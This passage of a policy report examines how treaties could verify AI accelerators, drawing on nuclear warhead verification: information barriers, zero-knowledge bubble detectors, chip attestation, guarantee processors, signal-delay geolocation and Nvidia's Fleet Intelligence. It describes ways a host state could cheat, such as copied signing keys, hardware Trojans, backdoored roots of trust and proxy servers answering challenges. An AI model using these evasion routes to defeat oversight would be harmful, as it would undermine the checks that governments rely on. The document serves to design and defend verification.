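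A counting rule could also help with in-house accelerators, whose speed may be secret. The parties could agree to count each one as, say, 1,000 trillion operations a second, whatever its real speed, so the inspector would only have to count chips. The host could exploit the rule by building faster chips, so the inspector's government would want a high figure. The host could then keep the speed secret, but it would use up its allowance sooner.

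None of these treaties required anyone to examine a warhead closely. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains that most treaties so far have dealt with delivery systems such as missiles and bombers. If a future treaty requires states to dismantle warheads, the inspector will need to know that each one is real. Otherwise, the host could dismantle a mock-up and hide the weapon elsewhere, as *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) warns. Radiation from a warhead can show that it is genuine, but it also reveals the warhead's contents, which are a military secret.

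### Information barriers

The usual proposal is an information barrier, equipment that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only an agreed result. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe how such a device works:

1. A detector near the warhead's container turns each gamma ray it catches into an electrical pulse. A ray with more energy produces a higher pulse.
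2. Electronics measure the pulses and sort them by energy. The resulting spectrum depends on which radioactive materials the warhead contains, how much there is and how they are arranged, so it has to stay secret.
3. A computer inside the barrier checks the spectrum against a test that both sides have agreed on.
4. A green or red light shows whether the warhead passed.

The test can check a warhead for a few agreed attributes, such as plutonium above a minimum mass. No one has to record a classified spectrum in advance, but the test is easy to cheat, since a plain lump of plutonium might pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in their 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, that the host knows exactly which fakes will pass.

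Alternatively, the computer can compare the spectrum with a template recorded from a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, perhaps because she picked it at random from a deployed missile. Templates are harder to fool than attribute checks and take minutes to compare, whereas attribute checks can take hours. However, someone has to store the template, which is itself secret.

With either test, both sides have to trust the same device. The host must be confident that it leaks nothing, even when it breaks down. The inspector must be confident that the green light reflects a real measurement and that the host hasn't installed a hidden switch. Engineers call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. The two conflict because the inspector would like to take the device apart after using it, but by then it has handled secret data and the host won't want to let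 it go.

The equipment was often complicated. For a project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), American researchers built a system that used five computers to measure six attributes. A later version ran on Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser conclude that, after thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a system that satisfied both host and inspector.

Inspectors can test a detector without opening it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes a method in which software tries many settings and compares the results with a trusted reference, and demonstrates it on a sodium-iodide detector like the one in TRIS, an American template system. But such a test could miss a hidden switch triggered by a secret signal, just as ordinary chip testing can miss a hardware Trojan.

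### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough for both sides to trust. They built an information barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has about 19 million times as many.

They chose the 6502 partly because it is so old that its designers could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead inspection nobody had yet thought of. The processor is also too slow, and the computer's memory too small, to leave much room for hidden functions. Hobbyists have photographed the 6502 and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Its features are about 8 micrometres wide, more than ten times the wavelength of visible light, so they are visible under an ordinary microscope.

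The device records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes in a typical inspection. It sorts them into 12 energy ranges and compares the count in each range, *M*, with the template's count, *T*:

χ² = (*M*₁ − *T*₁)² / *T*₁ + … + (*M*₁₂ − *T*₁₂)² / *T*₁₂

If a range has 440 counts and the template has 400, that range adds 4 to the total. The item fails if the total exceeds an agreed limit.

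Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine item. For the fake, they added a weak caesium source to the cobalt. They measured each item 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. The whole program was about 4,000 bytes, small enough for an inspector to read in full.

The experiment shows that the calculation doesn't need a modern computer, but it used small laboratory sources, which are much simpler than warheads. The Apple also needed two new circuit cards, one to power the detector and one to digitise its pulses, and an inspector would have to trust both. Factories still make the 6502, so she would also need proof that the processor is an old one or matches the old design. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing it with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope. This would be much easier than checking an AI chip, because the 6502 is tiny and its design isn't secret.

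### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the secret measurement altogether. They had earlier illustrated the idea with marbles. Suppose a host has two bags of 37 marbles and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing it. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair. The inspector picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. The host then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If those two buckets started with 5,212 marbles, both now hold 5,249. The inspector sees that the totals are equal but can't work out that each bag held 37, because he never saw the starting number.

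For warheads, the marbles become bubbles. The detectors are glass tubes filled with a gel that contains tiny droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. A tube therefore keeps its own count without any electronics. The comparison has four steps:

1. The host and inspector agree on a total, say 1,000 bubbles per tube.
2. In private, the host preloads each tube with the bubbles that a genuine warhead would leave missing. If 400 would form behind the warhead at that position, the host preloads 600.
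3. The inspector decides at random which set of tubes goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test.
4. A neutron source irradiates both, and the two sides count the bubbles.

The results for one tube might look like this, if 550 bubbles would form behind a fake:

| Item | Preload made for | Preloaded bubbles | Bubbles added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Genuine | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
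| Fake | Genuine | 600 | 550 | 1,150 |
| Fake | Fake | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | Fake | 450 | 400 | 850 |

A count of 1,000 varies by chance by about √1,000, or 32, so totals of 850 and 1,150 stand out. A cheating host can preload tubes to match its fake, but the inspector may put those tubes behind the genuine warhead. With one reference and one fake, the host has an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3% chance of escaping it through five rounds.

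The random variation in the bubble counts must not reveal anything about the warhead either. If the host could preload exactly 600 bubbles into a tube every time, only the 400 produced by neutrons passing through the warhead would vary, by about 20. An inspector who saw many results could infer the 400 from that variation. The host therefore uses neutrons to create the preloaded bubbles too, so the total varies by about 32 however many neutrons the warhead lets through.

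Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on 5-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium instead of a warhead, using seven tubes and an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. When the cubes matched the reference pattern, the counts varied no more than chance would predict. The method easily detected three fakes, in which the researchers had mirrored the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was less clear for a fourth, in which they had replaced one steel cube with aluminium. Chance would produce a deviation that large in 1.3% of genuine cases, so an inspector who rejects items only below 1% would have passed the fake. More bubbles or repeated tests would make such a fake easier to detect.

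Philippe and colleagues also worked out the odds when the host presents several items at once. If there are *n* items including the reference, and a mismatched set passes by luck with probability *β*, a cheating host escapes with a probability of at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

For ten items and a *β* of 0.1, this is 0.19. They think that risk might already deter a host, and repeated tests would increase it.

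A panel led by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had reviewed the protocol in 2014. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which they thought could also be useful with other equipment. But the protocol only shows that the items are alike, so if the reference is not a real warhead, they might all be empty containers. Picking the reference from a deployed missile helps, though a suspicious inspector might think the host had put a fake there.

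The panel also worried that errors could leak information. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the tubes would show the preload, which would reveal the secret. A slightly misplaced warhead would leave faint outlines, which could become clearer over many inspections. One remedy would be to mix up the tubes before anyone reads their counts, so nobody knows which position each count came from.

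Fast neutrons also have trouble distinguishing isotopes, variants of the same element. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) warns that a host might exploit this by substituting a different isotope. Methods that use resonances, the energies at which a particular isotope interacts strongly with radiation, can detect the swap but have generally protected the secret less completely. For *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built a prototype from separate analogue components that counts neutrons only in chosen energy ranges. Earlier versions recorded the whole spectrum. The X-ray project mentioned above limits the data differently. Its detector has only one pixel, so it takes no picture.

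### Three inspections or seven

Even good equipment leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. In the early 1960s, seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a ban on all nuclear tests would have required inspectors to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

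Daley argues that no expert had calculated either number, and that each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. A rough calculation supports him. If one of 50 ambiguous tremors in a year were a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of catching it and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither quota would give certainty. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

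Detection has improved greatly since then. According to Baker, a worldwide network designed for 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. The treaty it was built for, which would ban all nuclear explosions, is still not in force.

Opponents of an arms-control agreement can also exaggerate real technical weaknesses in verification to argue against it. In the test-ban debates, opponents correctly pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but they assumed that this would be easy and that nobody would notice the digging. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly point to the chip cells that look identical from the back and present this gap in one imaging method as proof that nobody can verify anything.

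### From warheads to chips

Letting inspectors choose what to test at the last minute would also work well for AI chips, because a host that doesn't know which accelerators they will pick has to keep all of them compliant. Limiting a test to one agreed question, as chemical weapons inspectors do, would also work in a data centre.

Templates are much less useful for chips than for warheads. A warhead's compliance depends on what it is made of, so a match with a genuine warhead is enough to verify it. Identical accelerators can run different computations, and a chip's compliance depends largely on what it computes. At best, a template could show that nobody has altered a particular chip. It would miss a backdoor that the reference chip shares, just as the neutron test would pass a row of empty containers. The neutron method is also far too coarse to inspect chips. It had difficulty with a 5-centimetre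 cube, while a Trojan might consist of a few cells, each about a micrometre across or smaller. Cryptographers have other zero-knowledge proofs that can verify computations without a template.

Baker is more hopeful about the nuclear comparison, arguing that with enough preparation, AI agreements would face mostly problems that nuclear treaties have already overcome. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their missile bases. States allowed inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuges. Inspections also started small. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

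This is good evidence that states will tolerate inspectors close to their secrets, and it suggests that counting chips is politically realistic. It is weaker evidence for checking what is inside the chips, because the nuclear treaties succeeded largely by avoiding such measurements, and measuring warheads through an information barrier was never included in a treaty. Baker's conclusion also depends on a method for checking chips that researchers have yet to develop.

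Software might help protect secrets during such checks. Ben Harack, who was lead author on *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues in *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (2026) that code has an advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they see. Both sides can read the code in advance and confirm that it keeps only the agreed result. But the code still has to run on hardware that both sides trust, a requirement the warhead projects struggled to meet. Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on today's systems against a determined United States or China.

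Daley expects better monitoring to create new problems. Suppose the host reports each week how many hours its accelerators ran. A rival with good analysis software could combine these reports with satellite images and hiring data to guess when a new model is due. If the host responds by reporting less, the inspector becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the host more worried about spying. Daley therefore wants the parties to test in advance what each report reveals, both alone and combined with other data, and to limit how long the inspector may keep the reports.

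His argument applies best to detailed records such as weekly logs. No software can extract more than one bit from a green or red light, but both sides would still need to trust the device that controls it.

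## Can a chip prove what it is and what it runs without revealing its design?

Many AI chips already contain a root of trust, a circuit that holds a secret key and uses it to sign reports about the chip's identity and software. This process is called attestation. Chip makers added it mainly for cloud customers, who want to know that the computers they rent are running the software they expect. An inspector could check such a report without opening the chip or seeing a circuit diagram.

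### How attestation works

For a single accelerator, the process looks roughly like this:

1. The factory, or the chip itself, creates a private key and a matching public key. The private key stays in the root of trust, where no software should be able to read it. The maker signs a certificate that ties the public key to a genuine chip of that model.
2. When the chip starts, it first runs code built permanently into the silicon. Before this code starts the next program, it computes the program's fingerprint, a number of typically 256 or 384 bits that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the program. That program does the same for the one after it.
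3. The root of trust combines the fingerprints into a running record. If *M* is the record so far and *S* is the next piece of software, the new record is *M*′ = H(*M*, H(*S*)), where H is the function that computes fingerprints. Software can add to the record but can't erase anything until the chip restarts.
4. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge.
5. The root of trust signs the challenge together with the record.
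6. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the challenge is hers, and compares the record with reference values, the fingerprints of approved software.

If the host loads a forbidden program that then starts the approved one, the forbidden program's fingerprint is already in the record, so the final value is wrong. The challenge prevents the simpler trick of saving a good report, changing the firmware and then sending the saved report again.

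Nvidia uses this method in its data-centre GPUs. Each GPU signs its measurements with a certificate based on Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia generates reference values whenever it builds the firmware, and an Nvidia service compares the GPU's measurements with them and returns a pass or a fail. The customer learns the result without having to read the firmware.

### What the inspector learns

If everything in the chip works as intended, the inspector can draw these conclusions from a valid report:

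| Question | What she learns | What she still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip answered? | One that holds a particular key | Whether it is the chip in front of her |
| What software did it start? | Software with approved fingerprints | What the software does, unless someone she trusts has read it |
| What is it computing? | Nothing, unless the approved software records it | The model, the data and the purpose |
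| How do its circuits work? | Only the model named in the certificate | The design, and any hidden change to it |
| How many chips are there? | At least one for each key that answers | How many the host has not declared |

The report reveals very little about the design, because it consists mostly of keys, fingerprints and version numbers. Nobody can turn a fingerprint back into the software, but anyone who has a copy of a program can compute its fingerprint and look for a match. An inspector could therefore learn that the host runs a public firmware version with a known flaw.

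For an in-house accelerator, the inspector has no public firmware to compare against. The two sides could send a joint team to read the firmware on the host's premises, compile it there and record the fingerprint. This would reveal more than the attestation itself, since firmware that controls a chip's power, memory and connections also partly describes them. But the host would still not have to show the netlist or the layout.

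Attestation is also fast. The inspector needs a working week to walk past the 10,000 accelerators in the example data centre, but she could challenge all of them over the network in minutes. She would still have to visit, because a chip in another building could answer just as well. The attestation report mainly covers what the chip loaded when it started, so it may not show whether someone later took control of approved software through a flaw.

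### Certifying a workload

To learn what an accelerator computes, the inspector needs the chip to protect and record its work. Confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, could help. The hardware encrypts the data or blocks access to it, so even the machine's operator can't read it. Before sending data, a customer uses attestation to check which program is running in the protected area.

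To inspect a data centre, both sides would first read and approve an analysis program. The host would then run it in the protected area and give it secret records, such as logs or model weights. The hardware should stop the host from changing the program, which would give the inspector only the kind of answer both sides had agreed on. This would work like the information barriers used for nuclear warheads, but the program would examine computations instead of radiation.

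Baker and colleagues propose that chips log traces of their activity for this kind of confidential analysis. For a training run, the chip could produce a certificate as follows:

1. Approved software records the fingerprints of the training code, the data and the model's starting weights.
2. It counts the chip's operations during the run and takes further fingerprints of the weights at intervals.
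3. It adds the fingerprint of the finished model, and the root of trust signs the whole record.

The inspector receives a few fingerprints and a total. If the agreement requires the model to pass a safety test, the host can run the test in the protected area, where the program first checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one on the certificate. This prevents the host from training one model and submitting another for testing.

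The chip-hours covered by certificates and recorded idle time must also add up to the total available. In one day, 10,000 accelerators provide 240,000 chip-hours. If only 228,000 are accounted for, the missing 12,000 are equivalent to 500 chips working all day. The forbidden training run from the earlier example would take five years at that rate, so the inspector would have time to ask for an explanation. If half the chip-hours were missing, she would have to act within months.

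Baker and colleagues think features inside the chip could eventually give more precise results than any other verification method, but they also list a basic unsolved problem. Even if the inspector trusts the software that runs the chip, she still has to verify what the workload's code does and where its models and data are, and the host may be disguising them. For example, a program called "customer service" has a valid fingerprint even if part of it trains a forbidden model.

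### What the inspector has to trust

A valid signature on the report shows that the signer had the private key. To believe the report's contents, the inspector has to trust the people who made the chip and its software.

A dishonest designer could build a root of trust that records one program and starts another, or that signs any record when it receives a secret signal. The factory could make the same change without telling the designer. If the factory creates the private key outside the chip, someone there could keep a copy and use it on an ordinary laptop to sign valid reports for an accelerator running something else. The reference values can be wrong too. If the approved firmware contains a hidden function, every chip that runs it will pass the check.

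A customer renting a GPU can often accept these risks, because she mainly distrusts the cloud operator, and it is Nvidia that makes the chip, the certificates and the reference values. In the example data centre, however, the host makes all of these itself. It could keep all 10,000 private keys on one computer and use that computer to answer every challenge, so a valid report would add no evidence beyond the host's own declaration.

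Even such a report could be useful later. If a whistleblower revealed what the chips had really computed, the inspector could compare the signed record with the new evidence, and the host could hardly blame the discrepancy on a clerical error. But this helps only after someone else has uncovered the violation.

The two sides could reduce the risk of copied keys by having inspectors watch each chip generate its own key. The root of trust could still contain a backdoor, and to rule that out, inspectors would have to check the circuits against a declared design and search the design itself for backdoors.

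An honestly designed chip can also fail if the host attacks it after it is made. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that undermined commercial confidential computing, including attestation. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to withstand such attacks. A cloud customer who trusts the operator's guards may accept that limit, but an inspector cannot, because the host controls the building and has years to attack its own chips.

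### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

The inspector would have much better reason to believe the report if both sides had checked the part that signs it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes how this might work. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would add a "guarantee processor" to each AI device to produce verifiable claims about what the accelerator has done and will do.

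The guarantee processor would have an open design that anyone could audit, while the accelerator beside it could stay closed. An enclosure around both would respond to tampering. If someone drilled into it, for example, it would erase the keys the device needs to sign reports.

Suppose the agreement caps how fast accelerators exchange data. If the host's own chip enforces the cap, the inspector has to search the whole chip for a way around it. But if every connection out of the enclosure passes through the guarantee processor, that processor can enforce the cap, and she needs to check only it and the enclosure. A Trojan in the accelerator could still run an undeclared calculation, but the results would have to get past the guarantee processor to be of much use in a large training run.

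The host could keep the accelerator's hardware description, netlist and layout private, but it would have to disclose how the accelerator connects to the guarantee processor, including link speeds and data formats. If the agreement also covers what the chip computes, the guarantee processor has to interpret the accelerator's instructions, so the host would have to explain at least some of them. For a chip that nobody outside the host's country has used, these disclosures would matter, though they would reveal far less than the full design.

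### Building a processor that rivals can trust

Aarne and Petrie expect most existing commercial security modules to fall short. Makers often integrate them closely with their own processors, which makes them hard to copy into other companies' chips. Makers also design the modules for less determined attackers and rush new chips to market, and buyers can't easily judge the result.

Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful about open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for roots of trust, and seL4, the core of an operating system. But experts may miss weaknesses in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rivals design the parts together and make each other justify every choice, since a planted weakness would probably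 be hard to justify.

The enclosure may be harder to get right than the processor. Engineers can mathematically prove some properties of software and circuits, but they have no comparable way to prove that the enclosure's sensors will detect every intrusion. Aarne and Petrie therefore think countries may be able to adapt existing processor designs but have to develop a new enclosure.

If two blocs of countries can't agree on a single design, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then work only if the other processor behaved the same way. The blocs would still need a trusted enclosure to protect the circuit that compares the outputs, perhaps with one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

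Aarne and Petrie illustrate the cost with an increase from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. At the assumed $30,000 per accelerator, that would be $3,000 instead of $1,500, or $30 million instead of $15 million for the whole data centre. A host could afford this but might worry more about the lock, because a bloc could disable its rival's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

"Flexible" in the name refers to rules that the parties can update. In the basic version, a new set of rules takes effect only if every designated approver agrees. Aarne and Petrie also consider supermajority votes. Updates would expire so that nobody could keep using old rules indefinitely, and a baseline set of rules would serve as a fallback. Requiring unanimity protects a state from having its chips restricted against its will, but it also lets a state that benefits from a loophole block the update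 that would close it.

Countries would also have to supervise the whole supply chain. A cheating state could corrupt the manufacturing process, divert devices to a secret data centre or tamper with them in place. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. The register would also have to include chips without a guarantee processor, or a host could avoid the rules by using older chips.

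Much of this remains a plan. According to Baker and colleagues (2025), engineers still had to develop thoroughly vetted open designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper protection. Chipmakers would then have to adopt them. The systems that companies were deploying in late 2026, such as Nvidia's, relied on the maker's own root of trust.

Published time estimates are vague. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of the system could grow "relatively quickly" and that very high assurance is likely "given sufficient time". They expect the first devices to be improvised and perhaps not trustworthy enough for rival states. Baker and colleagues think companies could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip. The host of the example data centre could therefore probably get only a weaker version for its 10,000 existing accelerators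 without replacing much of its equipment.

### How signal delay limits distance

Attestation by itself does not show where a chip is. But a reference server can measure how long the chip takes to answer a challenge, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must have come from nearby. If the round trip takes time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* to whatever answered satisfies

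*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Suppose an accelerator is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a reference server in Singapore. The cable is 400 kilometres long, and signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. The round trip takes four milliseconds, and the chip needs another two to sign its answer. The server therefore receives the answer after six milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip can be at most

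300 × 6 / 2 = 900 kilometres

from Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, and an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The accelerator therefore can't be in Shanghai, provided that its key has not left the chip.

The calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum because a cheat might have a faster connection than ordinary fibre. It also counts the signing time as travel time. Subtracting the two milliseconds of signing time would tighten the limit to 600 kilometres, but a host that had secretly cut the signing time to a tenth of a millisecond could then place the chip up to 885 kilometres away and still pass.

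A slow response is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because a busy network can delay the signal and make an accelerator in Kuala Lumpur appear to be thousands of kilometres away. Using more reference servers helps, because each response time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must lie inside all of the circles.

This precision is often good enough to tell one country from another, but it is of little use for telling a declared data centre from a secret one 50 kilometres away, which adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip. If signing took two milliseconds, then even with the reference server inside the declared building, the test could at best show that the chip was within 300 kilometres.

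The method works only if the host has no copy of the chip's key. If the host keeps a copy on a computer in Singapore, that computer can respond in place of a chip running in Shanghai. A buyer of Nvidia's GPUs would first have to extract the key, but a host that issued its own keys might already have a copy.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Location checks are already entering commercial use because the United States wants to stop smugglers from bringing advanced AI chips into China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025.

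Nvidia introduced its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a small open-source program on their servers. The program collects data such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. It can only read data, not change the server's settings. Customers can also have their GPUs attested daily or on demand, but only if the GPUs are from the Blackwell or Vera Rubin generation. The service monitors chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but doesn't attest them.

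Nvidia's monitoring software estimates a GPU's location from network delays and data from the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Participation was voluntary at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the software would do much against smuggling. Nvidia then reportedly required participation from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to its chips.

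On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the company as saying that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

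TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for companies that refused. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia also gave no start date and did not say exactly how auditors would check the location.

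Accounts differ on how much Nvidia can see. Jacobs writes that the company can see if its chips appear in forbidden regions. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence does not give data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips on its own. Nvidia's technical description says the data go to a service Nvidia manages, which leaves unclear who may look at the locations. An arms-control agreement would have to specify exactly who may do so, because these data resemble the weekly activity reports that worried Daley.

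A smuggler would also be unlikely to install the program on stolen servers. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped a customer in Malaysia the servers with Blackwell chips that were reportedly found in Shanghai. If that customer had been required to use Fleet Intelligence, the chips would probably have stopped reporting. That would have given an auditor a reason to ask about them, though chips also stop reporting when they break or someone unplugs them.

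### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress wants to make such checks compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the act needed to enter the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but the act was likely to become law.

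The Chip Security Act would direct the Department of Commerce to require a way to track or inventory advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached forbidden users. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement.

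The department could choose inspections, signed declarations by companies or location checks by signal. The declarations are also called attestations, but they are ordinary statements by people. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that location checks were the cheapest option, and MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade.

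The committee's version mentions only "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company could move incriminating items off the site before an expected visit, and argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice. The objection is sound, and a treaty would need the same rule.

The industry has expressed less confidence in public than in private. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests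 for confirmation. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests that some form of tracking is feasible, but does not show that it would withstand a determined state's efforts to defeat it.

The act would make it possible to locate chips but not to switch them off. Foster has announced a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A chip with this feature could enforce a rule as well as report on it, and a foreign buyer would have to trust whoever issued the licences.

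### The H20 dispute

China had raised this problem the year before. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

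Nvidia denied the allegation, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

Neither side could easily prove its case. China could buy H20s and examine them in its own laboratories, but failing to find a hidden function would not prove there was none. Nvidia could have disclosed more of the design, but that would have exposed its secrets, and China would still have had to search it. Attestation could not settle the dispute either, because the chip would sign its report with Nvidia's key and compare its firmware with Nvidia's reference values.

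### From export controls to a treaty

A government enforcing export controls has an advantage that a treaty inspector would often lack. The American government can rely on Nvidia to design the chip, issue its keys and provide the reference values, and its main worry is that the buyer will tamper with the finished product. A buyer that wants the chip has to accept the conditions. A state that builds its own accelerators doesn't need the inspector's country as a supplier, so it can refuse those conditions or offer a root of trust that only its own engineers have seen.

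Imported chips would not solve the problem for a treaty, because the host, rather than the inspector, would then distrust them. If a Chinese data centre used Nvidia GPUs, an American inspector might believe the chips' reports, but the Chinese host would suspect that the circuits producing those reports could also spy on it. China's complaint about the H20 shows that a host may raise this suspicion even when nobody has publicly demonstrated a backdoor.

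The two kinds of agreement also restrict different things. An export rule mostly governs who has the chip and in which country, while a treaty may let the host keep all 10,000 accelerators and restrict only what they compute. Location checks would help inspectors notice if declared chips moved abroad, but they would not show what the chips compute, so a chip in its permitted location could still train a forbidden model.

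A remote shutdown would be even harder to accept between rivals than between a seller and a buyer. Whichever state controlled it could disable the other's data centres in a crisis, and an attacker who stole the control key could do the same. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A treaty could also leave out the shutdown and use the chips only to produce evidence, leaving governments to decide how to respond to a violation.

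Any such treaty would have to apply in both directions, because China will want to challenge American accelerators if an American inspector may challenge Chinese ones. Neither government is likely to let the other write all the reference values or issue all the certificates. A guarantee processor that both governments had designed, or two processors that had to agree, would therefore work much better than a system like Fleet Intelligence, which one company runs for its own products.

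## Can devices outside the chip make inspecting its design unnecessary?

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the circuits that sign it, and in the example data centre the host designed those circuits. Several researchers therefore propose checking the accelerator from outside, without inspecting its design, by recording its input data, output data and power draw. An inspector who could account for all the chips' work this way would have little reason to ask for the netlist, though she would still need some facts about the chips.

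### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

An early version of this idea still relied on the chip to keep the records. During training, every chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes firmware that would occasionally pause the chip, compute a fingerprint of those weights and store the fingerprint. The pauses would have to come at random times, because the host could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each one.

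The host would keep the weights themselves and a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Later, the inspector would pick some chips at random and read their fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the host would have to produce a transcript that leads to the matching weights.

Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so the two sides would repeat only a few stretches between saved copies of the model's weights. They would do this on a small isolated cluster that both trust, and check that each stretch ends close to the next saved copy. A host that had trained a forbidden model would have to hand over the incriminating transcript or invent a false one that leads to the same weights. Researchers have already defeated earlier tests of this kind, and Shavit leaves a reliable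 test as an open problem.

The inspector would not need to check many chips. Shavit estimates that checking 60 chips a year out of 100,000 gives a 90% chance of catching a training run that would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year.

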